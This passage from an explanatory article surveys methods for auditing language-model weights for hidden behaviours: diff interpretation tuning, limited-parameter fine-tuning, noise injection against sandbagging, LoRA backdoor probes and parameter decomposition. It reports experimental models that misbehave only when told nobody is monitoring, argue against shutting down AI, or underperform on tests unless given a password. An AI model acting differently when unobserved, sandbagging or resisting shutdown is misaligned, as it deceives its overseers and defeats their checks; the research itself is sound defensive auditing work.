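Khilar's method finds part of a trigger but doesn't reveal what the trigger does. Goel and colleagues developed Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT) to describe the hidden behaviour without finding the trigger. DIT trains a LoRA adapter that, when added to a fine-tuned model, makes the model generate a written description of how its weights have changed.

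To train the adapter, the researchers first make thousands of fine-tuned versions of one model, M₁, M₂ and so on, and write a correct description yᵢ of each. They then add the same adapter A to every version, ask a question q and adjust only A to minimise

loss = average over i of −log p(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + A)

The loss is low when each version gives a high probability to its own description. The question and the adapter are the same for every version, so the adapter can achieve a low loss only by using the differences between their weights.

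Goel and colleagues first tested DIT on models like the one that talked about basketball after a secret code. They made 4,760 rank-1 weight differences, each with its own topic and code, and trained the adapter on all but 100 of them. They asked the remaining 100 models, "What topic were you trained on?" Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. DIT averaged 4.76 without being given the codes, while guesses based on 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38.

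DIT did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character, which it had not encountered in training. It averaged 4.66 with the character at the start of a message and 4.58 with the character at a random position. It also worked on higher-rank LoRA adapters. Among fully fine-tuned models, it still did well on Gemma3-4B but noticeably worse on Qwen3-4B.

For the second test, which involved more detailed information, Goel and colleagues invented thousands of news headlines, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, and expanded each into 100 stories. They fine-tuned a separate model on each set of stories without showing it the headline. A new DIT adapter then had to make each model output its headline. It did this better than a language model that summarised a story written by the fine-tuned model, partly because the summary included extra details from the story.

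But an adapter trained for one of these tests was "essentially useless" for the other. DIT can find a topic that nobody suspected, but the auditor has to know in advance that the model has a hidden topic rather than, say, a false belief about the news. Each model in the tests had also learned only one thing. Goel and colleagues hope that training on more varied examples will help.

### Can a language model read another model's weights?

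A general-purpose language model might be able to read weights without special training. Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and asked what the networks had learned. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated their experiments on new networks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, writing down the grading rules before each experiment.

In one experiment, Kundu fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small open model from Google, into three pairs of models. One model in each pair was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users even when they were wrong, and the other was truthful. Claude had to tell which was which. It could analyse the weights with Python code, and it had the vocabulary and the embedding table, which turns each token into a vector and was the same in every model. With these, it could relate directions in the weights to particular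 words.

Claude picked the sycophantic model in all six attempts, two for each pair. Guessing would get all six right once in 64 tries, or once in 8 if both attempts on a pair always gave the same answer. In the original study, GPT-6 Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. It succeeded on all three pairs when it could also see which earlier words the models attended to in prompts it had written. The two studies used different fine-tuned models, so the results do not show which system is better at reading weights.

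Claude knew which trait to look for and had only two models to choose between. It did worse when Kundu asked what data a network had learned from. It answered "English" in all 15 attempts when given the middle layers of three small language models trained on Python code, Japanese in Latin letters and English. Claude had no embedding table to connect the weights with particular characters, but GPT-6 Astra also lacked one when it correctly named the language in all six attempts on the original study's networks.

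## Can a behaviour be amplified when no earlier version of the model is available?

Amplifying a weight difference or a logit difference requires two models. An auditor may have only one, because a developer can release a finished chat model without releasing the version from before the last stage of training. Zheng and colleagues found that a model built on different pretrained weights is a poor substitute for the missing version.

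An auditor can still make a second model by training the released model a little further towards a behaviour the auditor suspects, such as flattery. The released model then serves as the reference. If it already flatters some users, a little extra training should be enough to produce a model that flatters everyone.

### Training a small share of the parameters

Kane and colleagues call their version of this idea limited-parameter fine-tuning. They collect 200 to 500 examples of an assistant openly showing the suspected behaviour. They pick a random fraction p of the trainable parameters, freeze the rest and train briefly, usually for 100 steps. In the larger models, the trainable parameters are the entries of a LoRA adapter. At regular intervals, the model answers new prompts, and another language model rates how strongly the answers show the behaviour.

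Some behaviours are hard to learn even when every parameter can change, so the researchers divide by the score from full training:

recovered elicitability = score after training a fraction p / score after training all the parameters

A value near 1 means that training a few parameters brought out as much of the behaviour as training all of them. The value means little by itself because some behaviours are easier to learn than others, so the researchers compare it with the value for a similar model thought to lack the behaviour, or for other behaviours in the same model.

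A simplified example shows why p matters. Suppose one model has a hidden behaviour, with log-odds of −7 on ordinary prompts, and another lacks it, with log-odds of −17. Suppose also that full training adds 100 to the log-odds, and that a fraction p of that training adds 100p.

| Share of parameters trained | Model with the behaviour | Model without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09% | under 0.001% |
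| 1% | 0.25% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 95% | 0.09% |
| All | about 100% | about 100% |

A tester who read a hundred answers would probably see no difference between the models before training or after full training. Real training is less regular than this, but Kane and colleagues found the same pattern, with the clearest differences usually between 3% and 25%.

### Models that misbehave when nobody is checking

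Kane and colleagues first built five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a different behaviour that appears only when the system prompt says that nobody reviews the answers. The behaviours were agreeing with faulty reasoning, ignoring obvious dangers, leaving tasks unfinished, arguing against shutting down AI systems and recommending instant gratification. In one training example, a user who had not exercised for 12 years asked where to book a hotel for a marathon they were running in a month. The target answer warned about injury if the system prompt said that answers were audited, but recommended a hotel near the start line if it said that they were not reviewed. Each model had a control trained on the same requests, but always with the good answer.

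The researchers then tried ten prompting attacks on each model. Five prefilled the answer with words such as "Yes — when I infer that I'm not being monitored, I tend to". The other five had the model complete a text, such as a bug report about the assistant. The models with hidden behaviours gave incriminating answers at rates indistinguishable from those of their controls.

This tested whether a model would confess to the behaviour, since an answer counted only if it admitted, described or explained it. Most of the prompts already described the behaviour, so a control could easily give such an answer without having it. An auditor who thought to write a system prompt about unreviewed answers would have seen the behaviour directly.

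When the researchers fine-tuned only 5% of the parameters, on examples that did not mention oversight, all five models showed their hidden behaviour more strongly than their controls did. The gap was usually largest when 3% to 10% of the parameters were trained. It might be smaller if the comparison were with an ordinary model, because the controls had learned to give the good answer even when nobody was checking.

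In another experiment, Kane and colleagues used no controls and trained each of the five models on each of the five behaviours. At 5%, four of the models came close to the level full training produced, but only on their own hidden behaviour. None of the five easily learned to leave tasks unfinished, perhaps because this means stopping partway through a list, whereas the other behaviours are all forms of prose. This design is the closest to the situation of an auditor who has only one model, because it compares behaviours with each other and needs no second model.

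An auditor will rarely guess a hidden behaviour exactly. To test whether an approximate guess is enough, the researchers trained seven Qwen3-14B versions from AuditBench on behaviours that were only related to the hidden ones. For a model that invents citations, the training examples added a wrong author to a paper whose real author was in the prompt. For a model that defends the dignity of objects, the examples were statements that old laptops deserve respectful handling. All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the adapter was trained.

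These seven were the easier cases, because Kane and colleagues screened 13 models and kept only those that clearly showed their documented behaviour when triggered. This excluded the models trained to flatter users or to favour Russia's interests. The control was also a model that an auditor in this situation would not have. It had not gone through AuditBench's training, so the result could partly mean that any earlier fine-tuning makes a model's behaviour easier to change.

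### Behaviours that arose by themselves

Kane and colleagues also tested two open models with unusual behaviour that nobody had added for an experiment. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress when it keeps failing at a task, usually after several turns of conversation. Training 15% to 25% of an adapter on distressed answers to puzzles brought out as much distress as full training did. Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B, which do not have this tendency, showed less distress at those fractions than after full training.

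The researchers then compared distress with two habits that Gemma had no known tendency towards: answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. With 5% of the adapter trained, the distress score rose from 15 to 35 out of 100, while the scores for Greek and birds stayed below 1. The recovered elicitability for distress was 0.89, but part of that comes from Gemma's starting score, since an untrained Gemma would get about 0.38. During full training, the distress score peaked at 61 after 20 steps and then fell to 39. Measured against that peak instead of the final score, the 5% run recovered only 0.57. The difference from Greek and birds is still large, but the exact ratio depends on when training stops.

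The test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is more convincing because all three behaviours started near zero. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, had run a large automated search for prompts that make this model behave strangely. They found prompts that make it falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out at the user (in roughly a million attempts) or recommend hard drugs (in about 920,000). Kane and colleagues trained the model on each behaviour separately.

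| Behaviour | Did the search find it? | Recovered elicitability at 5% | Smallest share at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have run code | Yes | 0.64 | 5% or less |
| Lashing out in anger | No | 0.00 | 10% |
| Recommending hard drugs | No | 0.00 | 15% |

The ranking matches the search results, but there may be another explanation. Developers commonly train chat models not to abuse users or encourage drug use, so Qwen may have resisted those examples. A false claim to have run code, by contrast, looks much like an ordinary helpful answer. A better control would be another kind of false claim that was searched for but not found.

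### Does the training reveal the behaviour or teach it?

Anyone can train a model to misbehave, so the obvious objection is that the auditor creates the behaviour they claim to find. Researchers distinguish between eliciting a capability the model already has and teaching it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the two can look identical at first, because a model with a dormant skill and a model without it may get the same score before training, and both may improve with more data.

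Eliciting a capability a model already has and teaching it a new one differ in how much information the training has to supply. Picking one of 1,000 things that a model can already do takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Teaching it the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions takes 1,000 bits. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has a capability, a few bits from a single example can often bring out much of its best performance. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gain from fine-tuning. Restricting the number of trained parameters therefore leaves room to elicit existing capabilities but very little to teach new ones.

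Kane and colleagues apply this idea to tendencies instead of skills. Gemma, for example, can write Greek but has no tendency to do so unasked. Every training run teaches the model something, so the misbehaviour at the end comes partly from the training examples. The evidence for a hidden behaviour is that one model needs less training than another to show it, or that it needs less training than other behaviours do.

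If training only taught the behaviour, a model that already had it hidden should have no advantage, whatever fraction of its parameters was trained. Kane and colleagues found a clear advantage at intermediate fractions, which disappeared when too many parameters were trained, as expected if full training can teach the behaviour to any model. Part of this pattern is built into the measure, because recovered elicitability equals 1 for every model when all the parameters are trained. Kane and colleagues also did not fully train the controls for the five Qwen3-8B models. The AuditBench experiment is better evidence on this point, because its results are the raw rates at which each model showed the behaviour.

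Training a model on a single example can bring out abilities it has been hiding. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests, which is called sandbagging. One team made five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had to identify those two. When the second team trained a model called Cedar on one correct solution per test, Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team correctly concluded that it was sandbagging.

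Harmless models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and the team wrongly continued to suspect it. Almost every model became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, but training had clearly taught them to win, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could copy the winning moves from the example. The other sandbagging model, Oak, gained about 35 points on hacking challenges in a later check, although the password raised its score by only 13. With training allowed, the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

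Oak also shows that training on a related task can fail. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and training it on an example from one usually improved its scores on others. Oak underperformed only on the hacking challenges, and training it on examples from other tests barely improved its scores on them. Limited-parameter fine-tuning could similarly miss a narrow hidden behaviour if the auditor's guess about it is slightly wrong.

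Earlier studies had some success with a more general approach, training models not to refuse requests. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) found that this was among the elicitation techniques that worked on models with password-protected skills. When Taylor and colleagues tried it, refusals fell almost to zero but test scores mostly got worse. They note that earlier studies often used training data much closer to the tests.

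Kane and colleagues have not measured how often their method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour. The method also does not identify what triggers the behaviour, so a positive result gives an auditor a reason to search for the trigger. Each suspected behaviour needs its own examples and several training runs. A run on Gemma took about an hour of GPU time, so checking 100 behaviours at seven fractions each would take around 700 GPU hours.

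### Measuring how far an adapter has to move

An auditor can also fix the amount of learning and measure how much the weights had to change to achieve it. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, do this for image classifiers that may contain a backdoor, such as a small patch that makes the classifier label any picture "airplane". They train a separate LoRA adapter towards each class and compare its weight change ΔW with the model's own weights W:

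energy = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

alignment = ⟨W, ΔW⟩ / (‖W‖ ‖ΔW‖)

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and ⟨W, ΔW⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If W is diag(3, 1), the change diag(0.3, 0) slightly strengthens something the matrix already does, and it has an energy of 0.09 and an alignment of 0.95. A change that puts a 1 in the top right corner has an energy of 0.32 and an alignment of 0.

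A backdoor already gives the classifier a way to reach one class, so an adapter for that class should need only a small, well-aligned change. Arazzi and Nocera put the size of each adapter's change (its energy) and its alignment on a common scale across the classes, subtract energy from alignment and pick the class with the highest result. When a fifth of the training images carried the trigger, the method identified the right class 86.7% of the time, without a reference model or any knowledge of the trigger.

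The probe worked better with larger adapters. On one image dataset, its success rate rose from 48% at rank 1 to 96% at rank 8 and 100% at rank 64. Kane and colleagues found the opposite, probably because the two methods measure different things. Full training can bring every model to the same score, which hides the differences between them, but their weight changes can still differ in size and direction.

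The method had trouble with subtle backdoors and clean models. On another set of models, the full procedure found the right class 42% of the time when only 1% of the training images carried the trigger. It also raised a false alarm on a quarter of the clean models.

Nobody knows yet whether this method would work on language models. A classifier has a fixed list of classes to try, but a language model's possible behaviours can't all be listed. Arazzi and Nocera also found that the energy depends on whether a model is familiar with a kind of content, and that it was no lower for images from the training set than for new images of the same class. A language model is familiar with flattery from pretraining whether or not it flatters anyone, so the energy may not reveal whether it does.

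### Adding noise to the weights

Adding random noise to a model's weights can help reveal hidden abilities without a guess about what they are. It requires only a test on which the model might be underperforming. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that noise should almost never make a model that isn't sandbagging much better at a test, but that it might disrupt a sandbagging model's underperformance before it damages the underlying ability.

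The researchers added random numbers to the weights at 100 increasing strengths, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and divided the best score by the score without noise. This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for honest models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging models. In the most realistic test, Mistral Large read a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems without noise, and two of the noisy versions solved all 30.

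The largest ratios are less impressive than they look because many of the models were instructed to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly, which can push a score far below chance. A ratio of 10.3 is possible only if the original score was below 10%. With four options, random guessing would score about 25%, which is at least 2.5 times the original. Noise could therefore produce a large improvement just by stopping a model from following its instructions. The mathematics problems don't have this difficulty because they are not multiple-choice.

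Taylor and colleagues later tried noise on Cedar and Oak, which had learned to imitate a weaker model instead of simply answering wrongly. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but noise usually raised scores a little in both cases, so a small improvement could not show that a particular model was sandbagging. In models that had only been told to underperform, noise had typically doubled the score.

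## How can a whole model's weights be split into parts that each do one thing?

Light retraining tests one suspected behaviour at a time, and comparing two models shows only what changed between them. Splitting all of a single model's weights into parts requires neither a suspected behaviour nor a second model. If each part did one recognisable thing, an auditor could check the parts for any that should not be there.

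The method that needs the least compute is to take the singular value decomposition (SVD) of every weight matrix. In 2022, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, did this with OpenAI's GPT-2 models. They compared each singular vector with the vectors the model uses to score tokens and listed the tokens that matched best. In the later layers, about 70% to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors gave a list with a clear theme. Deleting a singular vector mostly changed the scores of tokens related to its theme. *Beyond Components*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, also uses singular directions to look for separate computations inside a single attention head or feed-forward block.

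A clear theme suggests what a part is about, but the network may still not use that part as a unit.

### What SVD cannot find

Suppose a network represents three topics in an activation of two numbers, using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. A matrix that passes each topic on along its own direction is the sum of three rank-one components, one per topic, and equals diag(1.5, 1.5).

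SVD splits this matrix into two components, because a two-by-two matrix has at most two singular values. The two values are equal, so any pair of perpendicular directions is an equally valid answer, and a tiny change in the matrix could change which pair SVD returns. We can tell that the matrix handles three topics only by looking at its inputs, each of which points in one of three directions, and at what later layers do with its outputs.

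Later layers also determine which parts the network needs. When the input is (1, 0), the full matrix outputs (1.5, 0). Without the components for the other two topics, the output is (1, 0), which is shorter but points in the same direction. The network needs those two components on this input if later layers respond to the output's length, but not if they respond only to its direction.

Many researchers believe that language models store more features than their activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. A feed-forward matrix in a small model might have 768 rows and 3,072 columns, so SVD can split it into at most 768 components, even if it does more separate things than that.

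### Three versions of parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition avoids both problems by learning the components while the model runs on text. It can use more components than the matrix's rank, and it evaluates them by their effect on the model's final output. A group of researchers, now mostly at Goodfire, has developed three versions.

In the original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), each component was a full set of weights for the model, so a hundred components for a model with 67 million parameters would take 6.7 billion numbers. APD estimated which components mattered on an input using gradients, which only approximate the effect of removing a component. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) called APD impractical because it required too much computation and was sensitive to its settings.

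Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), uses rank-one components that each belong to a single matrix, so it needs far less memory. It trains a network to predict which components the model can do without, instead of estimating their importance from gradients. It then removes random amounts of those components and checks the output. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares this to Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower without making it fall.

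SPD worked on toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. On language models, removing components at random missed combinations whose removal ruined the output. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which searches for these combinations during training and discourages components that do several unrelated things.

### Four requirements

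VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is whatever the rank-one components leave out. Bushnaq and colleagues call each rank-one part a subcomponent and reserve "component" for a group of them, but they rarely needed the groups. They set four requirements:

- The components and Δ must sum to the model's weights.
- The model should need as few components as possible on any one token.
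- Removing any combination of unneeded components, wholly or partly, should leave the output the same.
- Each component should be as simple as possible.

The model may need a component at one token but not at another, so VPD learns a causal importance g for every component at every token. A value of 1 means the component must be kept, and a value of 0 means it can be removed. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0, which prevents the method from leaving useful computation there.

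A component can respond strongly to a token without being important. One component in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It usually has high causal importance only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem". After "she" or "they", it still responds, but removing it usually has little effect on the model's output.

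A separate neural network calculates the importances. It reads the activations entering every matrix, including those at later tokens, and outputs one number per component at each token. Based on its published dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose.

### Why removing everything at once is too weak a test

An obvious way to check the importances is to remove every component with an importance of 0 and see whether the output stays the same. But as with any ablation, two components that cancel each other can pass this test, because removing both leaves the output unchanged.

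Suppose that on some token, component A adds 5 to the logit for "cat" and component B subtracts 5.

| What is removed | Change in the logit for "cat" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0 |
| A only | −5 |
| B only | +5 |
| Half of A | −2.5 |

If both components had an importance of 0, the decomposition would look correct. An auditor might then delete B because of something it does on other texts, expecting no effect on this one, but the deletion would multiply the odds of "cat" by about 150.

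A decomposition could pass the weak test even if it had nothing to do with how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a lookup table of the training data, with a separate component for each text that reproduces the model's output on that text alone. On any given text, one component is enough and all the others can be removed. The decomposition fails if some of the supposedly unneeded components are left in, because their effects add to that of the correct one.

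VPD therefore multiplies each component by a mask m, calculated as

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A component with an importance of 1 always has a mask of 1, so it stays whole. With an importance of 0.5, its mask can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and with an importance of 0, anywhere from 0 to 1. The model's output should stay nearly the same for every choice of r. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the change with the KL divergence between the original and masked models' predictions.

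This requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the model's output on one text and another set explains its output on a second text, the two sets together should still explain both outputs. A researcher could then build an account of the whole model from many small ones.

### Random and adversarial masks

No computer can try every possible mask, so SPD chooses r at random. Random masks would expose components A and B, because they would change the logit by about 1.7 on average. They are much less effective when the cancellation involves many small components.

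Suppose 50 components each add 0.1 to a logit and another 50 each subtract 0.1. With random masks, most of the effects still cancel, and the logit typically changes by about 0.3. A mask that keeps the 50 positive components and removes the 50 negative ones changes it by 5, but random sampling would almost never produce that mask.

VPD looks for such masks by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting r in whichever direction makes the output worse. It also uses random masks, mainly because training can stall early without them. When the researchers trained a decomposition without the adversarial search, they could find masks that made its predictions worse than random.

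The search can also be too strict. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits still add a little noise to the output, but this noise normally cancels out. The hundred small components could be noise of this kind. If the search could choose a new mask for every text, it would keep all the positive noise and remove all the negative noise, and every circuit would wrongly appear necessary.

To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues limit how closely the search can fit a mask to a particular text. During training, they carry the values of r over from one batch of texts to the next and adjust them only three times per batch. During evaluation, they start again on each batch but use the same values for all its texts. A mask that does damage under these conditions probably reveals a real flaw in the decomposition.

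The sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows how much the type of mask matters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that would still predict "her", at first using the importances themselves as masks, and found a set of only six. Most of these passed information about the princess's sex from one token to the next, and the rest responded to the verb "lost" and made a pronoun more likely.

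With these six components alone, the probability of "her" rose to 89.5%, well above the full model's. But when an adversarial search put back some of the other components that favour different words, the probability fell below 0.05%. When the selection also used adversarial masks, it kept 150 components, and the probability of "her" under adversarial masks was 44.3%.

Many studies look for the part of a network responsible for a task by removing everything else and checking whether the network can still do the task. Bushnaq and colleagues think their result casts doubt on the small circuits found this way.

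### Keeping the components simple

A rank-one component can still do two unrelated things. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues found components that seemed to do one thing when the dot product vᵀx was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Penalizing the number of components needed does not separate the two behaviours, because one shared component never incurs a larger penalty than two separate ones.

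VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a component is important. If that number is s and every importance is 0 or 1, the penalty is proportional to

s × log₂(1 + s)

A component that is important on 512 tokens in a batch has a penalty of about 4,610. If it is split into two components that are each important on 256 tokens, their combined penalty is about 4,100, which is 11% lower. Bushnaq and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the logarithm, that a component used more often has to be specified more precisely, but they chose the formula mostly by trial and error.

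The full training loss has five terms.

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the worst masks found | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | High causal importances | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Components that are important on many tokens | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | The average squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

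The weights on these terms are not directly comparable because the terms have very different sizes. The two reconstruction terms raise importances, since an importance of 1 protects a component from removal, while the importance and frequency terms lower them. A component keeps a high importance only if removing it would harm the output enough to outweigh the penalties.

The importance term adds up gᵖ over all components and tokens, and p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A component with an importance of 1 adds 1 to the term at any value of p. Two components with an importance of 0.5 together add 0.5 at p = 2, but about 1.5 at p = 0.4. Training therefore starts by allowing many components to be partly important, which makes the problem easier to optimise, and gradually favours a few that are fully important.

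### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which they trained on English text and code. They decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices but not the table that converts tokens to vectors and back. That table holds more than half of the parameters, so the decomposition covers about 28 million of them.

The decomposition started with 38,912 components, of which 9,972 were still in use after training. On an average token, about 205 of the components in use (2.1%) had an importance above zero. The second layer had 848 components in use, compared with 3,709 in the first and 3,472 in the last.

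To test whether the components reproduce the model, the researchers left out the remainder Δ and measured the loss on new text. They also looked up how far into its original training the model had reached the same loss, a measure called pretraining compute recovered.

| Components used | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
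| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.72 is equivalent to losing almost a fifth of the training compute, because models improve very slowly near the end of training. The most direct test of the decomposition keeps only the components with an importance above 0, which leaves about 205 per token. The model then predicts text about as well as the original did 12% of the way through training, and its perplexity rises from 15.0 to 18.9.

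The only comparable result Bushnaq and colleagues found was for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, which recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovered 8% to 27% when it replaced all the layers of its model. However, the two models differ enormously in size, and the measure depends on how efficiently each was trained.

The components held up less well when the adversarial search ran for longer.

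| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of roughly 8. So after 160 steps, the search had found masks that made the predictions far worse than guessing uniformly, even though it could alter only components that the decomposition had marked as partly or wholly unneeded. Some of this may be harmless noise that a strong enough search can always exploit. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness a decomposition needs, but they think much more is achievable.

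### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative to splitting a model's weights is to imitate what they compute. A transcoder is a wide network that learns to reproduce the output of a feed-forward block while using only a few of its own units, called features, at a time. A per-layer transcoder imitates one block, while a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several blocks. Researchers can study the features instead of the original block, but the features may compute the same result differently from the block.

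Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward blocks of their model with transcoders or with VPD's components and measured how much the loss rose. It rose less with VPD's components, whether they compared the two methods at the same number of active parts per matrix, active parts per block or total parameters in the active parts.

This comparison favoured VPD because it was trained to reproduce the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each block's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer performed better. They trained some transcoders with the original model's activations as input and others with activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders, then tested both groups with each kind of input.

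| Method | Rise in loss with original activations | Rise in loss with earlier errors included |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for but failed badly under the others. They had apparently learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, which improves the predictions without showing how the original block works. VPD's components are pieces of the original weights, so they are less able to compensate this way.

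To compare how interpretable the parts are, the researchers gave a language model several texts that activated the same part and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD's components did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way and better than transcoders trained on the final output. To get this result, the researchers had to ignore importances below 0.1, which contributed almost nothing to the model's predictions but made the components look much less coherent.

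Transcoders also tend to split features. When more features are available, they may replace a broad feature with several narrow ones, so the number they use depends partly on how many the researcher makes available. The transcoders used more features whenever more were available, but the number of VPD components in use (counted slightly differently from above) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the researchers increased the number available eightfold.

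Bushnaq and colleagues then looked for splitting by comparing the directions in which the parts write. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in the larger one, while only 2.7% of components in the smallest VPD decomposition had more than one in the largest. The 2.7% figure is weak evidence against splitting, because VPD's components may have few close matches of any kind. A match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and a component's best match averaged only 0.48 even when the researchers repeated the same decomposition with a different random seed.

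The low similarity between seeds also makes it harder to claim that VPD finds the parts the model really has. Whole rank-one components, which have to match in both the direction they read and the direction they write, had an average similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, an auditor who finds a suspicious component should repeat the decomposition and check whether something with the same effect appears.

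### One behaviour across several attention heads

Transcoders are hard to apply to attention, the part of a model that moves information between tokens, but VPD treats attention matrices like any other weight matrices. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head calculates how much the current token should draw on each earlier token. It multiplies the current token's activation by a query matrix and the earlier token's by a key matrix, then takes the dot product of the results. Researchers have usually studied one head at a time, although a behaviour may involve several.

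When VPD splits the query and key matrices into components, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of them. A pair with query component u_q v_qᵀ and key component u_k v_kᵀ contributes

(v_qᵀ x_now) × (u_qᵀ u_k) × (v_kᵀ x_earlier)

The outer factors measure how strongly each token activates its component. The middle factor measures how well the two components fit together, and differs between heads. It also depends on the distance between the tokens, because the model rotates the query and key vectors according to position. The second layer had 15 query components and 48 key components in use, which makes 720 pairs.

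One head in this layer gave about 60% of its attention to the previous token, a common pattern in language models. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to a single pair of components, one query and one key. The query component was important on 96.7% of tokens and the key component on 99.8%, and the two matched most strongly when the tokens were close together. The same was true in other heads, where both components also had substantial weights.

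When the researchers then removed the query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query component made no visible difference. Studying only the head with the strongest effect would have revealed just part of the mechanism.

The same query component also works with a different key component, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common linking words. This pair interacts most strongly at longer distances and directs attention to places where a phrase or line ended. A component's effect therefore depends partly on the components it works with, even when its own role is as simple as looking back. Because a single component can contribute to two behaviours, an auditor who removed it to stop one would disturb the other.

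### What the method still lacks

Bushnaq and colleagues trace how strongly components influence each other on a given text, but this does not explain how they work together. The nonlinear functions between matrices can combine two components' outputs in ways that a single measure of influence does not capture. They also have no general measure of how simple a component is, so they use rank-one components and penalise frequent use instead.

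Another difficulty is that causal importance separates components by when the model's output depends on them. A commenter on Bushnaq and colleagues' post announcing VPD wrote that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. Most circuits are probably more selective, but the model might use the circuits for a general habit, such as a polite tone, on nearly every token of its answers.

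VPD also takes a lot of compute and needs careful tuning. The decomposition processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model's original training, and each step ran the model several times, as well as the much larger network that predicts importances. The penalty on importance is one of the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the components no longer reproduce the model, and if it is too low, too many components are active at once.

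Bushnaq and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the work, but have tested neither. The first is to decompose a model using only texts on one subject, which would find only the components relevant to that subject. The second is to decompose only the weight difference from fine-tuning. This would combine VPD with the comparison of two models, and might separate a hidden behaviour from its concealment where keeping the largest singular component does not. Bushnaq and colleagues have edited a single component to make the model complete almost any emoticon with a surprised face, but they chose this example because the relevant components were unusually specialised.

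The model they decomposed is tiny compared with the ones people use. In their announcement, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the researchers described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that VPD's components become uninterpretable in larger models.

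## Does such a decomposition hold in larger models?

Bushnaq and colleagues expect parameter decomposition to need further improvement as researchers apply it to models larger than their own, which had 67 million parameters. Two other groups have since tried VPD on larger models, got poor results, and proposed their own methods.

### Why size makes it harder

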